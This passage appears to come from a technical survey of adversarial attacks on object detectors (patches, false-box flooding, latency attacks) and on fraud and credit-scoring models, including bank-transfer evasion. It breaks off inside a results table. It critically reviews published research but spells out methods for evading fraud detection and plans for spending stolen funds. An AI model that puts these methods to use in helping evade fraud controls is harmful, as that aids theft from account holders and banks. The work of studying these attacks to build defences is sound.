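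Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections of other objects, including moving ones, but they give no success rate. The patch had less influence on objects farther from it and failed to suppress objects that the detector recognized with high confidence.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a later outdoor test. Researchers fixed a patch about 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They also laid patches on the ground along its route. The patches were meant to produce false detections inside themselves and hide nearby objects, but the researchers found no frame in which this happened.

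### Choosing the pattern and its position together

DPatch and Lee and Kolter's patch both require the detector's gradients. PatchBandit, which MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, introduced in June 2026, needs only the detector's boxes and scores. It targets the class with the highest score in the unaltered image and repeats these steps:

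1. It picks a position from a grid, favouring those that have worked well or resemble ones that have.
2. It tries small random changes to the patch there and moves the pattern towards the changes that lower the target's score most.
3. If it stops making progress, it enlarges the patch.

An attack counts as a success only if the target's score falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. By this rule, PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLO v5, with a median patch area of 8.3% of the image. The rate was 89.7% against Faster R-CNN, with a median area of 0.9%.

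These results are not directly comparable with Lee and Kolter's because PatchBandit makes a new patch for each image, only has to suppress one class, and can place the patch on the object itself. Its search also uses the labelled position of the nearest object, which a real attacker would have to estimate. This information may not matter much, though, because a version without it did slightly better on YOLO v5, at 78.9%.

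Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It gives the median number of queries for YOLO v5 as 49 in one table and 1,079 in another. It reports a typical score drop of 0.075 on Faster R-CNN, which is impossible if nearly 90% of the attacks achieved a drop of at least 0.25.

In a small physical pilot, MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed one patch for a bottle and photographed it under four conditions, from 40 to 54 centimetres away. YOLO v5 classified the original bottle as a chair in one photograph and a television in another. It still recognized two other bottles, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew their boxes in the wrong place. The last two results would not count as successes under the rule for the digital tests.

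### Flooding the image with false boxes

Eykholt and colleagues' stickers made a detector report a stop sign on a bare wall. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) went further by disabling non-maximum suppression (NMS), the filter that removes duplicate boxes.

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels whose centres are 20 pixels apart have an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.67, so with an overlap limit of 0.5 NMS deletes one of them. If both shrink to 20 by 20 pixels around the same centres, they only touch, so their IoU is 0 and NMS keeps both.

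Daedalus changes the image so that the detector proposes many small boxes with high confidence. Its loss is an average over all the boxes in the classes that the attacker chooses:

L = E[(c − 1)² + (w · h / (W · H))²]

where c is a box's confidence, w and h are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. The first term helps boxes pass the confidence threshold, and the second shrinks them. Wang and colleagues also tried minimizing the overlaps directly, but YOLO v3 proposes 10,647 boxes, which form 56.7 million pairs. That version took 2,376 seconds per image, compared with 1,337 for the simpler loss, and it failed more often when they demanded a stronger attack.

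YOLO v3 reported 812 boxes in total on 100 ordinary photographs and 286,469 on the altered versions, or nearly 2,900 per image. At least 90% of the boxes were false even with the weakest attack, and up to 99.9% were false with stronger ones. The detector's mAP fell to zero in all but the weakest settings. The attack also worked against soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them.

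Requiring a minimum box size as a defence barely changed the results. Wang and colleagues also trained a network to clean the altered images, but more than 60% of the detector's boxes were still false afterwards.

They also printed the pattern as a poster, after filming the room where they meant to use it. The largest version worked from 0.2 to 1.8 metres away and within about 20 degrees to either side. At such short range, the poster might disrupt a camera that checks goods on a shelf, which is the use they simulated. Anyone looking at the output would probably notice the attack, because it fills the screen with boxes.

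### Slowing the detector down

A flood of boxes also takes time to process. In the worst case for NMS, none of its n candidates overlap enough for it to delete any. It compares the best box with n − 1 others, the next with n − 2, and so on:

comparisons = (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) makes up to 4,950 comparisons with 100 candidate boxes and up to 49,995,000 with 10,000, which is about 10,100 times as many comparisons for 100 times the candidates. If the best box overlapped all the others enough, NMS could delete them in one round, after only 99 or 9,999 comparisons. An attacker who wants to cause a delay therefore needs many small, spread-out boxes.

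Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, used this for what they call the first attack on an object detector's speed. They optimized a single pattern to add to every frame of a video:

minimize E[λ₁ · L_objects + λ₂ · L_area + λ₃ · L_IoU] over the pattern

L_objects raises the scores of candidates that would otherwise fall below the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a box with a score of 0.10 adds 0.15 to the total before averaging. A box that has reached 0.25 adds nothing, so the optimization then raises the scores of other boxes. L_area shrinks the boxes that pass the threshold, as in Daedalus. L_IoU penalizes any real detection that no longer has a closely matching box, which keeps the real detections in place and makes the attack harder to notice. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ balance the three terms.

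YOLO v5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes for a 640 by 640 pixel image. The table shows results on driving images, measured on an Nvidia Quadro T1000 GPU.

| Pattern | Candidates reaching NMS | NMS time | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Balanced | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Strongest | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The strongest pattern produced 240 times as many candidates, which raises the worst-case number of comparisons about 58,000-fold, but NMS took only 17 times as long. Part of the NMS time is fixed, and graphics processors do many comparisons at once. The worst-case number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of candidates, not factorially as Shapira and colleagues describe.

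Keeping the real detections also limits the delay. The balanced pattern lengthened total processing time by about 45%. It worked by placing most of its false boxes at the sides of the image, where driving footage contains fewer real objects. On general photographs, where objects can appear anywhere, a similar pattern got only 3,000 candidates through.

In a test on 15 video clips, the strongest pattern increased the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. At 30 mph, a car travels only half a metre in the extra time. The larger danger is a backlog. If a camera delivers 30 frames per second and the system processes every one in order, it falls 14 frames further behind every second. A system that skips old frames avoids this, but it analyses fewer frames of the road.

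The pattern covers the whole frame, and Shapira and colleagues added it digitally, so an attacker would need access to the video between the camera and the detector. They suggested a translucent sticker on the lens as future work. A pattern made for YOLO v5 did not slow YOLO v3 or v4, but a pattern optimized on all three slowed all three.

### Later delay attacks and an independent check

*Overload* (2023) points out that NMS takes negligible time on the powerful graphics processors researchers usually use, but enough to matter on the small computers inside cameras and vehicles. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) says the Overload attack could make a single image take ten times as long to process.

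The survey also describes Groundswell, which uses the usual positions of objects to decide where false boxes will interfere least. Its strongest version raised the time per frame from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds but kept only 18% of the real detections. A milder version kept 64% and took 24.0 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 3090, within the 30 milliseconds that Groundswell's designers allow for a self-driving car. DetStorm, which projects light into the scene, caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. This result is the most worrying because DetStorm doesn't need access to the video feed.

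Some of these attacks may be fragile. The survey describes EVADE, which independently tested four attacks (Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and a successor to Phantom Sponges) on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between model sizes, and each of three defences removed their effect on the number of final boxes. The two attacks that use one fixed pattern also failed when the test images came from a different collection, even another set of driving images. In Shapira and colleagues' video test, however, a pattern made from one driving collection slowed the detector on another, so success may depend on which collections the attacker uses.

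### Detectors without NMS

Detectors that don't use NMS, such as YOLO26 and the DETR family, lack the step that these attacks slow down. They do the same amount of computation for every image of a given size. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked YOLO26, YOLOv10 and RT-DETR in *TrackFlood*, and each detector's running time never changed by more than 1%.

False boxes are still possible, though, and they slow down the tracker that runs after the detector. A tracker compares every new box with every object it is already tracking, so 10 objects and 10 boxes require 100 comparisons, while 30 objects and 60 boxes require 1,800. The tracker can also keep a false object in memory for up to 30 frames after its last detection, so the work builds up.

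The TrackFlood attack raises the confidence scores of as many boxes as possible above the threshold and spreads the boxes out, so that the tracker treats them as separate objects. Gu and colleagues made one fixed pattern for each detector that changes no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255, and tested it on 593 new driving frames. They timed everything on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for vehicles and robots.

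| Detector | Boxes per frame, before and after | Tracker time, before and after | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 and 9.1 | 2.35 and 2.93 ms | 1.11 times as long |
| YOLO v10 | 5.9 and 14.2 | 2.26 and 3.60 ms | 1.24 times as long |
| RT-DETR | 22.8 and 65.4 | 3.06 and 6.80 ms | 1.22 times as long |

These delays are small. In a separate test with patterns of the same strength, the common tracker ByteTrack never missed the deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame. With changes of up to 32 steps, YOLO v10 with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed the deadline in 62% of frames. A slower tracker missed it in every frame. YOLO26 with ByteTrack took about three times as long but still met the deadline. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector and access to its video feed. Gu and colleagues did not try a physical version.

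RT-DETR has 300 slots, so it can never report more than 300 boxes, and an attack cannot make it produce as many false boxes as Daedalus does. It still produced the most false boxes of the three detectors in busy scenes.

Attacks that hide objects don't depend on NMS. PatchBandit succeeded on 59.1% of images against YOLOS, a transformer detector related to DETR, though MohajerAnsari and colleagues don't say whether their version used NMS. The AdvCaT clothing pattern also worked on Deformable DETR. Both attacks succeeded less often on these detectors than on Faster R-CNN, which suggests that the transformer detectors are somewhat more resistant, but they differ from Faster R-CNN in too many ways to attribute this to the lack of NMS.

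### What a cap on candidates costs

A simple defence against delay is to pass only the K highest-scoring boxes to NMS. With K = 1,000, NMS makes at most 499,500 comparisons, about 1% of the worst case for 10,000 candidates. Limiting the final number of boxes instead would save no filtering time. Shapira and colleagues object that a cap may discard real objects along with false ones, and that stopping NMS after a fixed time would also deprive the car of detections. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) proposes training the detector to produce fewer false boxes under attack, with a limit based on what the hardware can handle.

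Gu and colleagues measured the trade-off in capping how many boxes pass from the detector to the tracker. The table shows how many boxes the cap let through on unaltered frames and how much longer than normal the system took under the weaker attack.

| Detector | Cap | Boxes kept without an attack | Total time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 times as long |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07 times as long |
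| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 times as long |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 times as long |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 times as long |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 times as long |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 times as long |

With a cap of 10, RT-DETR loses more than half its boxes on ordinary frames to avoid an 8% slowdown. That is a poor tradeoff for a car, which would lose those boxes all the time and not just during an attack. Some of the lost boxes may have been mistakes, but Gu and colleagues counted boxes without checking which ones were correct. A cap of 40 removes few boxes from ordinary frames and would probably help more against the strongest attack, which made YOLO v10 report 238 boxes per frame, but they did not test that combination.

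They also did not test an attacker who knows about the cap. Phantom Sponges raises the scores of false boxes only to the confidence threshold, so a cap that keeps the highest-scoring boxes would probably remove most of them. An attacker could instead give the false boxes higher scores than the real objects, and the cap would then remove the real ones.

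## Image attacks adapted to transaction records

An attack on an object detector has to get past the steps that follow the network's scores, such as the confidence threshold. A fraud system also applies a decision threshold to its score, and standard image attacks fail if they ignore it. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony tested a model that judges loan applications against three attacks from a software library designed mainly for images. All three failed at first for this reason, but after some repairs they succeeded every time.

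The model was XGBoost, a common choice for fraud detection, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree compares fields with fixed cut-off values, so the fraud score moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. Cartella and colleagues therefore chose attacks that need only the model's outputs. Two of them, Boundary and HopSkipJump, start from a record classified as legitimate and move it towards the original fraud while keeping that classification. The third, ZOO (zeroth-order optimization), starts from the fraud and makes small trial changes to find which ones lower the score.

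### Attacks that stopped too early

A two-class classifier normally picks the class with the higher score, so its answer changes at 0.5, and the library's attacks had this threshold built in. Fraud systems usually use a much lower threshold because fraud is so rare in the training data that the model gives low scores to nearly everything, including many frauds.

A bank might flag every payment that scores above 0.05. An attack that stops once the score falls below 0.5 might lower a fraudulent payment's score from 0.60 to only 0.49, so the bank would still flag it. If the payment starts at 0.20, the algorithm treats it as already accepted and changes nothing. When Cartella and colleagues gave the three algorithms the real threshold, the success rate of each rose from 0% to 100%.

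ZOO also needed a new loss function. It solves this problem:

minimize ‖t′ − t‖² + r · f(t′) over t′

Here t is the original fraud and t′ is the altered version. The first term keeps the changes small, f measures how far the attack is from succeeding, and r sets the balance between the two. If P is the model's fraud score, the standard version of f is:

f(t′) = max(log P(t′) − log(1 − P(t′)), −ν)

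The number ν is a safety margin, often set to 0. For the payment with a score of 0.20, the difference between the logarithms is −1.39, so f is already at its minimum of 0. Cartella and colleagues replaced the formula with one that contains the decision threshold τ:

f(t′) = max(P(t′) − τ, −ν)

With τ = 0.05, the same payment now gives 0.15, and f reaches 0 only when the score has fallen to 0.05.

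### Making the altered record believable

Correcting the threshold was enough to fool the model, but the altered records contained values that no real application could have, such as a negative count or a yes/no field set to 0.3. The share of unrealistic values was 87% for HopSkipJump, 48% for Boundary and 2% for ZOO. Cartella and colleagues added a correction step after every change. It rounds values that should be whole numbers, sets negative amounts to zero and turns each yes/no field into 0 or 1. A field with several options, such as the purpose of a loan, has one column per option, and the correction selects the column with the highest value.

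Customers also cannot change some fields. For example, the lender's system fills in how much an applicant has borrowed in the past. Cartella and colleagues restricted each algorithm to a list of editable fields.

They also changed the way the algorithms measure distance. An image attack keeps every pixel change small so that nobody notices, but an investigator reading a loan application looks closely at some fields and ignores others. The new distance multiplies the change to each field by a weight w:

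w = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

In this formula, h is 1 if investigators check the field and 0 if they don't, and v is the field's importance to the model. The researchers choose α and β. With both at 0.5, the weights could look like this:

| Field | h | v | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and important | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Checked but unimportant | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Unchecked and unimportant | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
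| Unchecked but important | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

A change to an important field counts 19 times as much if the field is checked. The optimization therefore tends to change fields that influence the model without attracting an investigator's attention.

### Results on loan applications

The detailed results come from German Credit, a public collection of 1,000 loan applications. It contains no payment fraud, so Cartella and colleagues treated the 300 rejected applications as fraud. They assumed that investigators would check 10 of the 20 fields and applicants could not edit their age, credit history, guarantors, or personal status and sex.

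The researchers set the threshold at 0.192, which favoured catching risky applications over avoiding false alarms. On the test data, the model caught 82 risky applications, or 91% of them, but more than half of its alarms were false. They then attacked those 82. With the correct threshold, every attack succeeded on all of them, whatever the other settings. The table shows how many changes the attacks made to checked fields, with unrealistic values already corrected.

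| Attack | Ordinary distance | New distance | New distance, with some fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

Cartella and colleagues report that the new distance reduced the number of changed fields per application by up to 64%. This was for Boundary before they locked any fields, when the number fell from about seven to fewer than three. For the other two attacks, the reduction was only 16%. ZOO was already changing about two checked fields per application, and with some fields locked, the new distance made almost no difference to it.

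In one case, ZOO got an application accepted by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127. In the dataset's codes, the status changed from an account with less than 200 Deutsche marks to no account, which a lender might be able to check. Cartella and colleagues describe changes like this as highly imperceptible. However, they did not show any of the altered applications to an investigator, so counting the changed fields gives only a guess at what people would notice.

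Loan application data is also an imperfect substitute for fraud data. An applicant who asks for a smaller loan may be a lower risk, so the model may be right to accept the application, but a payment with a stolen card is fraud whatever the amount. Cartella and colleagues report similar results on a public dataset of card fraud and on a confidential one, but they give no figures for either.

### The test on a production system

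The researchers also attacked a fraud detection system in daily use, which they do not identify. They trained a surrogate model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted these to the real system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than their originals, but it automatically accepted only 6 of the 44 (13.6%). With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%. The researchers do not report how many of the 44 originals the system would have accepted unchanged.

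The algorithms achieved the 100% success rate against the same model they had been querying, because they could keep adjusting an application until that model accepted it. In the production test, they could query only the surrogate, and the real system classified the finished transactions.

The attacks are also designed to make the smallest change that works, so an altered transaction usually scores just below the surrogate's threshold. Suppose both models flag scores above 0.05. An altered payment that scores 0.049 on the surrogate might score 0.07 on the real system, which is lower than its original score but still high enough to be flagged. This fits the finding that most scores fell but few transactions got through. Cartella and colleagues suggest aiming for a lower score on the surrogate to allow for differences between the models, but they had not yet tested this.

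Even the 13.6% depends on the generous assumption that the attacker has the system's training data. Cartella and colleagues justify this by arguing that each layer of a security system should be safe even if another fails, so the model should hold up even if its data leaks. That is a reasonable way to test a model, but an ordinary fraudster would not have the data. The result is closer to what an insider or a thief with a copy of the database could do.

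### Rules that link fields

The corrections in the Sony study treat each field separately, but the fields in a financial record often depend on each other. Suppose an application lists a mortgage of 100,000 euros, card debt of 5,000 and total debt of 105,000. If an attack lowers only the total to 90,000, every value is still positive, so the corrections allow it. But the debts no longer add up to the total, which a simple check would catch. Aggregated features create similar dependencies in payment data.

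Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, enforce these links during the attack. The gradient-based part of their method, CAPGD, builds on projected gradient descent (PGD) and solves:

maximize L(x′, y) − Σ penalty(x′, ω) over x′, with x′ no further than ε from the original x

L is the usual loss, and the sum covers every rule ω that the record must satisfy. The penalty is zero if the record satisfies the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. In the example, the penalty would depend on the 15,000-euro difference between the total and its parts. After each step, CAPGD also repairs any field that a formula determines, so it would restore the total to 105,000. The attack can lower the total only by lowering the mortgage or the card debt.

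CAPGD is fast but sometimes gets stuck, so the full method, CAA, runs a slower genetic algorithm on the records where CAPGD failed. This algorithm repeatedly selects the most promising altered records and varies them. An altered record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

On LCLD, a credit-scoring dataset whose rules include nonlinear formulas, two older gradient attacks lowered the detection of rejected loans by at most 0.3 percentage points. CAPGD lowered it from 68.3% to 0.2% for one neural network, but only from 66.4% to 55.5% for another, STG. On a network traffic dataset with 360 rules, CAPGD had no effect on any of the five networks tested. A large number of rules can therefore make a gradient attack much harder, even when nobody wrote them as a defence.

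These tests used neural networks, while the Sony study attacked XGBoost. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) later tested CAA against XGBoost on LCLD. The share of rejected loans that the model detected fell from 67.9% to 10.3%, so it missed about 85% of the loans it would normally have caught. The datasets differ, but the Sony study's high success rate apparently did not depend on ignoring links between fields.

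CAA has since become a standard test. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used it to compare more than 200 models from finance, healthcare and security, with seven kinds of defence. Adversarial training seems to help a great deal in some cases. Djilani and colleagues report that an adversarially trained STG still detected 81.5% of rejected loans under attack. Ordinary STG detected 66.0% without an attack, so the adversarially trained version probably flags more loans in general, including some from good applicants.

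Many published attacks still ignore the links. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and counted how many took practical limits into account:

| Consideration | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 53 |
| Valid types and ranges | 38 |
| Fields the attacker cannot change | 33 |
| Links between fields | 28 |
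| All three kinds of limit on fields | 13 |
| Whether the record looks plausible | 11 |
| Whether the record keeps its true class | 6 |

The count of 28 is probably too high, because 13 of those studies rely at least partly on generative models or similar methods to learn the links from data. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the records generated by such models broke the rules.

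### Cost and profit

A believable record may still be useless to a fraudster if it costs more to produce than it earns. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that researchers should measure attacks on tabular data in money. They conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, but the change does have a price, which affects whether anyone would make it.

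They define an attacker's profit, which they call utility, as:

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here g is the gain if the system accepts the altered record x′, and c is the cost of changing the original record x into x′. The attacker goes ahead only if u is at least τ, a minimum sum of money (not the decision threshold). Raising a value may cost more than lowering it, and the costs of changing several fields add up.

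If disguising a payment costs 150 dollars, an attacker makes a profit of 50 dollars on a 200-dollar payment and 1,850 dollars on a 2,000-dollar payment. A test that gives every attacker a budget of 100 dollars would count both payments as safe. Kireev and colleagues found that defences built on a fixed budget can make a model weaker against attackers who care about profit. Defences that took profit into account worked well against both these attackers and attackers with a fixed budget.

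This approach also shows that even a success rate as low as the Sony study's 13.6% could be profitable. At that rate, a fraudster needs about seven attempts for each accepted payment. If each attempt costs 20 dollars, an accepted payment costs about 147 dollars, so the fraudster would lose money on payments of 100 dollars but make a large profit on payments of 2,000 dollars.

Kireev and colleagues leave out the important cost of testing records against the model. Their attacker can submit any record and see its score before deciding whether to go ahead, whereas a fraudster learns only from real payments. Kireev and colleagues do suggest subtracting the expected loss from being caught, which would account for part of that cost.

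Few researchers have followed this approach. Dyrmishi and colleagues single out one exception, a study in which Ghamizi and colleagues measured an attack on credit scoring by the money the bank lost.

### Transfer between kinds of model

The drop from 100% to 13.6% makes transfer the most important question for a real attacker, but only 15 of the 53 studies in the review tested it. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later reported a much higher transfer rate than the Sony study. Its experiments used a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The attack targeted a logistic regression model, which multiplies each field by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The fast gradient sign method lowered the share of frauds the model caught from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled this model,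 34 (94%) also fooled a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer.

A fraudster could not simply copy this attack. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers had replaced 28 of the 30 fields with principal components, which are mixtures of the original fields. The attack shifts every component, the time and the amount by 2.2. In one example, the amount goes from 19.73 to 17.53 and one component from −0.15 to −2.35. Fok and colleagues did not check whether any real payment could produce all these values together. Both models were trained on the same dataset, which makes transfer easier. Fok and colleagues also did not test random shifts of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the 94% depends on the direction of the shifts.

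The 56% is also odd. Fok and colleagues report that larger changes did not lower it further, but in logistic regression each increase in ε should lower the score of every fraud, and a large enough ε should make the model miss them all. One possible explanation is that the computer rounds the gradient to zero when the model is almost certain that a payment is fraudulent, so the method leaves that payment unchanged. If so, the 56% overstates the model's robustness.

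Djilani and colleagues tested transfer on LCLD while preserving the links between fields. The table shows how well loans altered using different surrogates worked against XGBoost, which detects 67.9% of rejected loans without an attack.

| Surrogate | Rejected loans detected by XGBoost |
|---|---|
| XGBoost itself | 10.3% |
| VIME, a neural network | 10.2% |
| TabPFNv2, a foundation model | 32.7% |
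| Random forest | 42.1% |
| STG, a neural network | 58.5% |

Attacks made with VIME worked as well as a direct attack, while those made with STG hardly worked. A random forest was a mediocre surrogate, although, like XGBoost, it consists of decision trees. An attacker would find it hard to know in advance which surrogate to choose. The target matters too, since no other model's attacks lowered STG's detection rate by more than about 6 points. With this much variation, neither 94% nor 13.6% is a good general estimate of how often attacks on financial models transfer.

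### Tabular foundation models

TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a newer kind of model that may change how banks build fraud systems. Such a model is a transformer trained in advance on many artificial tables. Users give it a set of labelled records, called the context, along with the record to be judged, instead of training it on their own data. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, the context held up to 10,000 records.

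TabPFNv2 and a similar model, TabICL, were no harder to fool than XGBoost. Under a direct attack with CAA, detection of rejected loans fell from 59.7% to 9.0% for TabPFNv2 and from 59.6% to 10.2% for TabICL. Djilani and colleagues then replaced records in the context with adversarial examples that kept their correct labels, a form of adversarial training that leaves the model's weights unchanged. This raised detection under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, about half the rate of the adversarially trained STG.

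*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of manipulation, including poisoned training data and distorted fields. TabPFN has the higher average score under all eight, but it also leads by 0.026 on unaltered data, and its lead shrinks under five of them. The tests do not include evasion attacks like CAA, so they don't contradict the earlier results.

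Foundation models could also make it easier to build a surrogate, because they need relatively little data. Djilani and colleagues tested this by attacking a foundation model using a copy with a different context. On hospital data, a copy with a tenth of the target's context worked almost as well as one with all of it. On LCLD, a fresh sample of loans from the same source worked better than the target's exact context. On a dataset of web addresses, however, the exact context worked better than part of it. An attacker may therefore not need the access to a bank's complete training data that the Sony study assumed, but would still need labelled records from a similar source.

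## Bank transfers built to pass an account-history model

CAPGD and CAA keep the fields of a single record consistent, but a bank's fraud model also uses an account's earlier transfers. A fraudster who has taken over the account can't change those. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tests an attack that works within this limit.

Their starting point is the gap between the raw transfer that a fraudster submits and the aggregated features that the model receives:

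z = A(r, h)

Here r is the raw transfer, h is the account's history, A is the bank's calculation and z is the resulting list of features. An image-style attack searches for a list z′ that the model accepts. To use z′, the fraudster would need a transfer r′ for which A(r′, h) = z′, and often no such transfer exists.

One of the feature sets in the study contains 27 features, such as the number of transfers in the past hour and the sum sent in the past 30 days. The fraudster has to send the money to an account they control, so they can freely choose only the amount and the time, which determine almost all the other features.

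### Editing the features directly

Carminati and colleagues also measured how well image-style attacks would work without this obstacle, by imagining an insider who could write aggregated features directly into the bank's system. They used three standard methods to alter frauds so that they would fool a neural network, then tested the altered frauds on a random forest trained on the same data and features.

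The two best methods fooled the neural network more than 98% of the time but the random forest only 16.1% of the time. The third fooled them 12% and 9.3% of the time, respectively. The random forest might have missed some of these frauds even without the changes, so the attacks may have caused fewer misses than these rates suggest. Another problem, besides the impossible records, was that the methods had to change the features a lot.

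*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way researchers handle impossible records can determine whether a model looks safe. It compared two approaches to attacking neural networks. The first ran an ordinary attack and discarded the invalid results afterwards, while the second repaired the record at every step.

On the LCLD loan data, the main repair concerned the monthly instalment, which depends on the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

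instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332 dollars. If the attack lowers the loan to 9,000, the instalment has to fall to 299 for the record to stay valid. Discarding invalid records after the attack left an average of 3.7 successful records out of about 26,800 test records. Repairing the instalment at every step raised the average to 2,071. When Zeng and colleagues also froze the fields that a borrower can't change, it rose to 2,832, because the attack no longer broke other rules.

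The result was different on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments. Repairs raised the number of valid successes from 0 to 94, but freezing fields cut it to 4. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model relied mostly on information outside the customer's control. But they treat each record as a separate row and don't recalculate an account's totals after each payment, which is the main difficulty with bank transfers.

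### Starting from a possible transfer

Carminati and colleagues avoid the difficulty of finding a transfer that matches a given list of features by starting with the transfer. Their program generates one that the fraudster could actually make, calculates the aggregated features it would produce, and passes them to a surrogate model. The fraudster submits the transfer if the surrogate classifies it as legitimate and drops it otherwise. The method doesn't need gradients.

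Each fraudulent transfer also changes the history the bank uses to judge the next one. In the earlier example, one transfer of 2,500 euros raised an account's 30-day mean from 100 to 700 euros. A second would raise it to 1,060, and after twenty the 30-day total would be 50,300 euros and the mean about 2,190. An amount that looked odd at first becomes typical for the account, but the number of transfers and their total become increasingly unusual.

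The attack requires three things that a fraudster may not have:

- a set of bank transactions on which to train the surrogate, from the same bank or another one
- about a month of the victim's past transfers, along with the available balance
- the ability to make transfers from the victim's account.

Carminati and colleagues consider the first the hardest to get because banks rarely release such data. Someone who controls the victim's online banking can usually see the account history, but a thief with only a stolen card can't.

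The method also works best on active customers, whose habits are easier to model. Among those with more than five transfers a month, the average was 18. The experiments excluded customers with fewer than five transfers in the dataset. Many customers probably have only slightly more, since the newer of the two datasets has only about eight transfers per customer over five months.

### The bank data and the detectors

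Both datasets came from the same banking group. The older one has 548,833 transfers by 53,243 customers, from January 2012 to August 2013. The newer one has 470,801 transfers by 58,481 customers, from October 2014 to February 2015. Carminati and colleagues trained the detectors on the newer data up to January and simulated the attacks in the February data.

The researchers started with real bank transfers from which the bank had removed known frauds. They worked with the bank's experts to create artificial frauds, which made up about 1% of the data. Some imitated a thief using stolen login details on another device, and others imitated malware sending money from the victim's own device. The frauds varied in total amount, number of transfers and duration.

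The six detectors were a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost, logistic regression, an active-learning system and BankSealer, which the bank was already using. The active-learning system combines a network that recognizes unusual transfers with a random forest that learns from analysts' decisions.

BankSealer, an earlier system from the same group, ranks transfers so that analysts can start with the riskiest (Carminati, Caron and colleagues, 2015, *BANKSEALER*). It builds three profiles. The local profile records how often a customer has sent similar amounts, used the same connection or paid the same recipient. The temporal profile checks whether the customer is sending more money, or making more transfers, than usual. The global profile groups customers with similar habits, which helps with customers who have little history.

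Leaving out weights and some adjustments, the local profile gives a transfer this risk:

risk = amount × Σ log(1/fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the share of the customer's past transfers that had the same value for feature i. If half of them had a similar amount and a quarter came at the same time of day, these two features add 0.7 and 1.4 to the sum. With shares of 2% and 5%, they would add 3.9 and 3.0. Multiplying the sum by the amount puts large unusual transfers at the top of the list.

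In the 2015 tests, BankSealer ranked up to 98% of artificial frauds correctly, but only 28% when malware sent the money to an Italian account from the victim's own device. The temporal profile, which ranks customers instead of transfers, raised that 28% to 59%.

### Three spending plans

The researchers simulated three plans for spending the victims' money:

| Plan | Victims | Planned transfers per victim | Amount of each | Total target |
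|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 2,500 euros | 4 million euros |
| 2 | 160 | 10 | 10,000 euros | 16 million euros |
| 3 | 320 | 5 | 15,000 euros | 24 million euros |

All three plans make 1,600 transfers, but their totals differ, contrary to what Carminati and colleagues say. They conclude that the third plan is usually best for the attacker, partly because it steals the most money. That comparison is unfair because the third plan aims to steal six times as much as the first. The third plan still steals a larger share of its target. Against the random forest, an attacker with little knowledge stole about 16% of the target under the first plan and 34% under the third.

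These amounts are also possible only if every victim has enough money. Under the second plan, each victim needs 100,000 euros in the account, and Carminati and colleagues don't list balances among their data fields.

### How often the transfers passed

In the black-box test, the attacker trained a surrogate random forest on the older dataset, using different features from the bank's. Under the first plan, it accepted 58.5% of the planned transfers. The table shows the results when the attacker submitted them, and the share of artificial frauds each detector caught before the attack.

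| Detector | Frauds caught before the attack | Evasion rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
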